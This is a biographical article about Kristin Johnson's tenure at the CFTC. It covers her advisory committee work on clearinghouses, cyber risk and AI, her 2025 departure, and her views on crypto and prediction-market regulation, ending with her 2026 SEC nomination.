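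No rule on clearinghouse recovery followed. On September 11, 2025, days after Johnson left, CFTC staff withdrew the 2016 guidance, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Withdraws Guidance On DCO Recovery Plans And Wind-down Plans* (2025). The staff considered further rulemaking unnecessary because they judged existing regulations and international standards sufficient, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Withdraws Wind-Down Guidance for DCOs*. That reasoning is fairly sound for the largest clearinghouses, which still have to keep their plans and had already put most of the guidance into practice. It is weaker for smaller ones, which would have faced the requirements for the first time.

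### Cyber threats

MRAC held a hearing on cyber threats in March 2023, some weeks after a ransomware attack on ION, whose software many brokers use to process derivatives trades. The attack had forced some of them to do the work by hand. Johnson returned several times to the risk of depending on suppliers like ION. When the CFTC proposed rules in December 2023 on how brokers and swap dealers should withstand disruptions, she argued that such rules should also cover outside companies that firms can't operate without.

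In December 2024, the committee considered recommendations on how clearinghouses should protect their systems when they depend on outside suppliers, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Advisory Committee Considers Reports on Risk Management, Cyber and AI*.

The same meeting included a report on the "basis trade" in U.S. government bonds. For example, a fund buys $100 million of Treasury bonds and sells futures on them at a slightly higher price, which locks in a gain of $100,000 after costs. If it borrowed $98 million of the money, it earns 5% on its own $2 million. But it has to keep renewing the loans and meeting margin calls. If lenders pull back, many funds may have to sell bonds at the same time. Johnson said the trade lowers the government's borrowing costs, but acknowledged concern about the growing role of funds that borrow so heavily.

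### Artificial intelligence

In January 2024 the CFTC asked the public for comments on AI in the markets it regulates. Its 20 questions covered how to define AI, what firms use it for, and how it could affect market manipulation and customer protection. MRAC's Future of Finance subcommittee discussed the subject on March 15, with four panels of regulators, academics and people from the industry.

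Johnson had studied AI in lending before she joined the Commission, and in her remarks that day she returned to biased data and to models whose decisions nobody can explain. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, Johnson (2024) also described a fraud in which criminals used AI to clone the voice of a parent company's director. They called a branch manager in Hong Kong and told him to transfer $35 million for an acquisition. He recognized the voice, and emails seemed to confirm the request, so he sent the money.

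She proposed adding questions about AI to the questionnaire the CFTC already sends firms when it examines their computer systems each year. She favored broad principles, such as explainability and good risk management, over detailed rules, and called for heavier penalties for people who deliberately used AI to commit fraud, manipulate markets or evade the rules. She also wanted the CFTC to lead a task force of eight federal financial regulators.

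Johnson already held an annual roundtable of U.S. and foreign regulators. The task force would have had the more specific job of sharing information and helping the AI Safety Institute, then a new body in the Commerce Department, develop guidelines for financial firms.

Heavier penalties would fit the Hong Kong case if the police could find the criminals, but wouldn't help when a broker's model sets margin unfairly without anyone intending it. The questionnaire is the most modest of her proposals and probably the most useful, because regulators can't write sensible principles for AI without knowing where firms use it.

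Gary Kalbaugh of the bank ING presented the subcommittee's work plan to the full committee on April 9. The plan concentrated on generative AI, which produces text and other content, and on machine learning with little or no human supervision. It began with a survey of how firms use AI, which could be voluntary or compulsory. The subcommittee would then consider whether to recommend new guidance or rules, or to leave the existing ones alone. It had three main questions:

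- Should firms have to explain their models and the risks, including models that they buy from others?
- Do the models need more testing, for example for bias, for security, or for whether they give the same output twice?
- Do senior managers understand AI well enough to supervise it?

Several people at the meeting were wary. Jennifer Han of the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, said that firms had used machine learning for 30 or 40 years and had presumably learned to manage it. She argued that every extra rule was a burden when the number of brokers was already falling, and that existing principles might be enough. Stephen Berger of the investment firm Citadel worried about the plan's scope because a footnote seemed to extend its conclusions to technology that was not AI. He also complained that another regulator's proposal covered "just using math". Kalbaugh replied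 to Han that learning systems with so little supervision were more recent and might be different enough to need separate treatment. Their exchange is in the CFTC's transcript of the meeting, *Market Risk Advisory Committee* (2024).

Han is right about rules that don't depend on how a firm makes its decisions. Manipulating the price of wheat is illegal whether a person or a program does it. Her argument works less well for supervision, because a manager who can't find out why a model made a trade can do little to supervise the model, however well the principle is written. The committee did not vote on the plan, and the subcommittee took it away to refine it.

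Johnson's warnings were more specific by the December 2024 meeting. She cited a Treasury report on how attackers can target AI systems themselves, for example by "poisoning" the data from which a model learns, or by getting it to leak confidential information. She called for an AI Fraud Task Force and tougher enforcement. (A May 2024 report on responsible AI in finance came from a different CFTC committee, which Goldsmith Romero sponsored.)

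The AI advice seems to have had little effect so far. CFTC staff issued an advisory on AI in December 2024, but in it they mainly reminded firms that the existing rules applied to them, which was close to what Han had asked for.

It is also unclear whether MRAC still meets. Its two-year charter began in April 2024, so the committee would have ended in spring 2026 unless the Commission renewed it. The agency still uses advisory committees in general. In March 2026 it was preparing to renew the forms it uses to recruit members, according to PRIA's *CFTC Renews Advisory Committee Qualification Forms* (2026). It then scheduled the first meeting of a new Innovation Advisory Committee for August 20, with AI, crypto and prediction markets on the agenda, according to Traders Magazine's *CFTC Releases Agenda for First Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026).

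## Departure in 2025 and return to teaching

Johnson might have left the CFTC early for another post. On June 13, 2024, President Biden chose her as his nominee for assistant secretary of the Treasury for financial institutions, according to the White House's *President Biden Announces Key Nominees* (2024). The assistant secretary's office develops legislation and coordinates with the banking agencies, the SEC and the CFTC, as Bloomberg's *White House Poised to Nominate CFTC’s Johnson to Treasury Role* reported.

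The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on Johnson's nomination on July 11, 2024. Brown (2024), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Sherrod Brown*, listed three other nominees that day, including Johnson's colleague Goldsmith Romero, whom Biden wanted to lead the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The full Senate did not vote on Johnson in the almost six months before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, when pending nominations lapsed. GAO's *Assistant Secretary*, a record of the vacancy, lists no action on her nomination. Banking Dive, however, reported that the nomination stalled when the Trump administration came to power. Johnson stayed at the CFTC.

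### Four announcements in eight days

Her term at the Commission ended on April 13, 2025. The law would have let her stay on, probably until the end of 2026, but on May 21 she announced that she would step down later in the year. In *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson On Her Departure*, Johnson (2025) explained that she had completed her term and had asked Emory for only three years' leave when she accepted the job, and she gave no political reason for leaving.

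All three of her colleagues had announced their own plans in the week before, in an order set out in FIA's *Johnson announcement could leave CFTC with one commissioner* (2025), from the Futures Industry Association:

- On May 14 Mersinger, a Republican, said she would leave at the end of the month to run the Blockchain Association, a crypto trade group. Her term ran until 2028.
- On May 15 Pham, the Republican acting chairman, confirmed that she would go once the Senate had approved Brian Quintenz as chairman.
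- On May 16 Goldsmith Romero, a Democrat, said she would leave at the end of May and teach law at Georgetown.

Johnson might not have been able to stay on anyway. President Trump had recently fired the two Democrats on the board of the National Credit Union Administration, another financial regulator.

From June, Johnson and Pham were the only commissioners, and neither could win a vote without the other. Daniel Davis, a former general counsel of the CFTC, had warned in May that disagreements between the two could delay enforcement actions and even the budget.

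On August 26, Johnson set September 3 as her last day. She warned against dismantling the safeguards that keep the financial system stable for the sake of growth, Prentice reported for Reuters. Argus Media's *CFTC commissioner Johnson to resign next week* (2025) noted that her exit gave Pham full control of the agency's orders.

It was unclear whether one person could legally act as the commission. Under the statute, a vacancy does not reduce the powers of the remaining commissioners. FIA noted that the statute sets no quorum, while Banking Dive put the quorum at two. The agency has nevertheless continued to operate with a single commissioner and issued final rules. Lothian (2026), in *The CFTM's One-Man Rule Is an Affront to Markets and Democracy*, sees a risk that firms will challenge such decisions in court.

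### The last day, at Brookings

On September 3, Johnson gave a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and took questions from Aaron Klein, a former Treasury official. The transcript, Brookings' *The Future of Financial Services Regulation* (2025), is the fullest public account of what she thought was going wrong.

Klein asked her what is lost when a commission has no members from the minority party. She said that when commissioners from both parties argue over a rule, the minority shapes the result even if it loses the vote, so policy doesn't swing as far when the other party wins the White House. Those swings cost businesses money because they have to keep changing how they comply. She added that a rule drafted without this debate would probably be worse.

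When the commission had only two members, the Sunshine Act, a federal law on open meetings, kept Johnson from discussing substantive matters with Pham outside a formal meeting. Johnson also revealed that someone had passed transcripts of closed meetings, in which commissioners discuss enforcement cases, to people outside the agency.

She cited Brooksley Born, as she had at her confirmation hearing. Born had been heavily attacked in the 1990s for suggesting that the CFTC look into over-the-counter swaps. Her example supports independence from political pressure more than bipartisanship, since her opponents included officials of her own party's administration. A full commission doesn't always reach a compromise, either. In May 2024 the CFTC had five members and split 3–2 along party lines over a proposal to ban election contracts. But the two Republicans did publish their objections, which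 gave the public and the courts an opposing view.

She was just as worried about the staff. The CFTC had lost a large share of its workforce within months, including many of its most senior people. She said that a lawyer who can draft a share prospectus may not be able to follow a swaps negotiation, and that the agency needs people who know both litigation and derivatives, which takes 10, 20 or 30 years to learn. She added that young lawyers train at agencies like the CFTC before moving to banks and law firms, so the losses would eventually hurt the industry too.

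When Pham merged the agency's enforcement task forces into two in February 2025, she said the simpler structure would focus on victims of fraud and end "regulation by enforcement", the practice of making policy by suing firms instead of writing rules. That is a reasonable complaint about some earlier crypto cases, but it doesn't address Johnson's point about expertise, because fraud in derivatives is often the hardest kind of case to prove. Johnson mentioned spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others. Investigators can only find it by sifting huge amounts of trading data.

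### Who may regulate crypto trading

Johnson told the Brookings audience that she had mostly avoided saying in public who should regulate crypto, because the decision belonged to Congress. But she argued that the CFTC can't assume power over the crypto spot market, because it doesn't oversee the spot market in any commodity, even crude oil or cattle. If Congress grants that power, she said, it should also apply the customer protections that the CFTC and the SEC have developed to crypto, and pay for more staff.

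A month earlier, Pham had announced a plan to let futures exchanges list spot crypto contracts without waiting for Congress. She relied on a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act that generally requires ordinary customers who trade commodities with borrowed money to do so on a CFTC-regulated exchange. Both women have a point, because the provision plausibly covers a customer who puts down $2,000 to buy $10,000 of bitcoin on credit, but it doesn't cover someone who pays the full $10,000, as many crypto buyers do.

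The question is still open. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would divide crypto regulation between the two agencies, stalled on September 15, 2026, when a motion that needed 60 votes failed 49 to 50. Both agencies have since been writing crypto policy under their existing powers, according to *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC's empty commission seats* (Almazora, 2026).

### LedgerX and FTX

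FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. It had lent customers' money to a trading firm that its founder also controlled, and the money was gone. LedgerX, a small derivatives platform that FTX owned, was still solvent and had enough resources to close in an orderly way if necessary. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold LedgerX.

LedgerX's customers kept their money, while FTX's customers joined its many other creditors. Johnson credited this partly to conditions that the CFTC had attached to LedgerX's license. Yet the Commission was increasingly granting licenses without such conditions, and Johnson said she was finding it hard to keep objecting politely.

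One company's survival is weak evidence for a general rule, and LedgerX was also much smaller than its parent. But the two companies had the same owner and went through the same crisis, so the comparison is better than most. The obvious argument against such conditions is that they make it more expensive to start an exchange.

She also described a gap in the ordinary rules on customers' money. By law, a futures broker must keep their money separate from its own and may not use one customer's deposit to cover another's losses. The CFTC tightened these rules after two brokers, MF Global and Peregrine Financial, failed. But the rules don't apply to every type of firm the agency licenses, so a company can choose a business model that avoids them. Johnson, whose May statement had set out the principle of "Same risks, same rules," wanted the Commission to close this gap.

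### Event contracts and licenses for sale

Johnson cited the University of Michigan's football game against New Mexico the previous weekend as an example of what event contracts cover. If a contract pays $1 for a Michigan win and trades at 90 cents, traders put Michigan's chances at roughly 90%. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts pays $900, and the seller puts up $100. The buyer collects the whole $1,000 if Michigan wins, and the seller collects it otherwise.

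Neither side can lose more than it has put in, but Johnson warned that some platforms were preparing to offer these contracts on margin to ordinary customers. If the buyer had to deposit only a tenth of the price, the same $900 would cover the deposit on 10,000 contracts, and the buyer would lose $9,000 if Michigan lost.

The Dodd-Frank Act lets the CFTC forbid event contracts involving certain activities if it finds the contracts contrary to the public interest. Mondaq's *Rewriting the Rulebook* lists these activities as terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and anything illegal under federal or state law, plus similar activities the agency may add by rule. In 2011 the CFTC banned contracts in the five named categories without defining them, and nearly every attempt to apply the ban has led to a dispute, according to the law firm Cahill.

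Johnson was "deeply disappointed" that the Commission had not finished its 2024 rule on political contracts during her time there. She did not want the CFTC to police elections and, like members of Congress from both parties, she worried about betting on them.

Her most specific complaint was that some firms applied for licenses to offer traditional financial products and, soon after approval, self-certified prediction contracts instead. She said others put themselves or their new licenses up for sale. She called this a "rent or buy my license" business and thought it might draw in more money from ordinary customers than crypto had. She named no firms. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction platforms, had announced in July 2025 that it was buying QCEX, an exchange the CFTC had licensed weeks earlier.

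These firms were using a procedure that Congress had created. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains that in 2000 Congress dropped the requirement that exchanges get approval for new contracts, along with the public-interest test for futures. A change of business plan or owner isn't evasion in itself. But when the CFTC examines an applicant that plans to sell interest rate futures to banks, it learns little about how the firm would treat thousands of people betting on football from their phones. Johnson's remedy was a rule written after public comment, which would also have let the platforms present their views.

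Many states consider sports contracts unlicensed gambling. The platforms also argue that these contracts are swaps, over which the CFTC has exclusive authority. Under Dodd-Frank, a swap can be a contract that pays on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", and sports results affect the income of teams, broadcasters and hotels. State gaming regulators dispute the platforms' argument in court. The wording is broad enough to give the platforms a serious case, but if any event that affects somebody's income qualifies, it is hard to see which sports bets would not be swaps.

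In September 2024 a federal judge overturned the CFTC's ban on the exchange Kalshi's proposed contracts on control of Congress, ruling that elections were neither gaming nor illegal activity. The agency dropped its appeal under Pham, who had blamed the Commission's earlier policies for delaying sensible regulation of prediction markets.

Quintenz (2026), in *Former CFTC Commissioner*, argues that prediction markets give small businesses, even a goat herder, the kind of hedging tools that Wall Street has had for decades. A herder could, for example, buy contracts that pay out in a drought. That is a real benefit, but it does little to justify a contract on a football game bought by someone with no other money at stake in the result. Quintenz has an interest in the matter, since he became a senior adviser to the industry's Coalition for Prediction Markets in July 2026, as Dawson (2026) reports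 in *Coalition for Prediction Markets names former CFTC commissioner as advisor*.

### The Commission since she left

Trump withdrew Quintenz's nomination for chairman in the fall of 2025 and chose Michael Selig, who replaced Pham that December and was still the only commissioner a year later. Matthew Rowland, a Democrat and one of the two nominees who would join Selig, used to work on Johnson's staff.

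Under Selig, the CFTC withdrew the 2024 proposal on event contracts in February 2026. It asked for general comments in March, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule*. In June it published a new proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which would define "gaming", set a test for when a contract "involves" a listed activity, and revise the procedure for deciding whether to forbid a contract. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, objected that the agency was misreading the statute and adding red tape that would make contracts harder to block.

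The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). If the rule keeps the proposal's 60-day delay, it will take effect in early 2027. It was made through public comment, as Johnson had asked, but a single commissioner adopted it. Johnson had also complained that regulators could see too little of the prediction markets. In November the agency approved separate reporting requirements for event contracts in which both sides put up the full amount they could lose, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

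### Teaching, commentary and a new nomination

Johnson returned to teaching, though not at Emory. She is now the Lyle T. Alverson Professor of Law at George Washington University. GW Law also lists her as a visiting professor at the London School of Economics and a research fellow at the Centre for Alternative Finance at Cambridge University's business school. At Brookings, she had said that some of her students were not yet born when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and that she wanted them to know the history of financial regulation.

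In 2026 reporters often asked Johnson about suspicious trading. In a CNBC segment on the oil market, she said there was an "unprecedented volume of well-timed, highly suspicious bets." Federal investigators were looking into oil trades made just before an announcement by President Trump that March. In October, *What The Heck Is Going On At The CFTC?* (Gouker 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that CFTC analysts had referred the trades to the enforcement division as possible insider trading, and that staff were then told to retract the analysis. If the report is right, the agency had staff who could spot the trades, and the problem was at a higher level. At Brookings, Johnson had warned mainly about losing such staff.

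She also spoke to CBS about a White House teleprompter operator who had allegedly made more than $100,000 by betting on Trump's speeches. If a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 when the president says a certain word, someone who has read the speech in advance could multiply their money by five at the expense of people who haven't. The Wall Street Journal quoted her on Kalshi's move into sports betting.

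On November 12, 2026, Trump nominated Johnson to a Democratic seat on the SEC, with a term ending in June 2029. The seat had belonged to Caroline Crenshaw, who had appeared beside her at the 2024 Treasury hearing. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, in *特朗普任内首现两党SEC提名 银行监管重点浮现* (2026), described Johnson as a relative moderate who had worked well with Republicans at the CFTC. The Senate Banking Committee approved her 24–0 on December 1. According to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026), the full Senate has to vote before the new Congress convenes in January.
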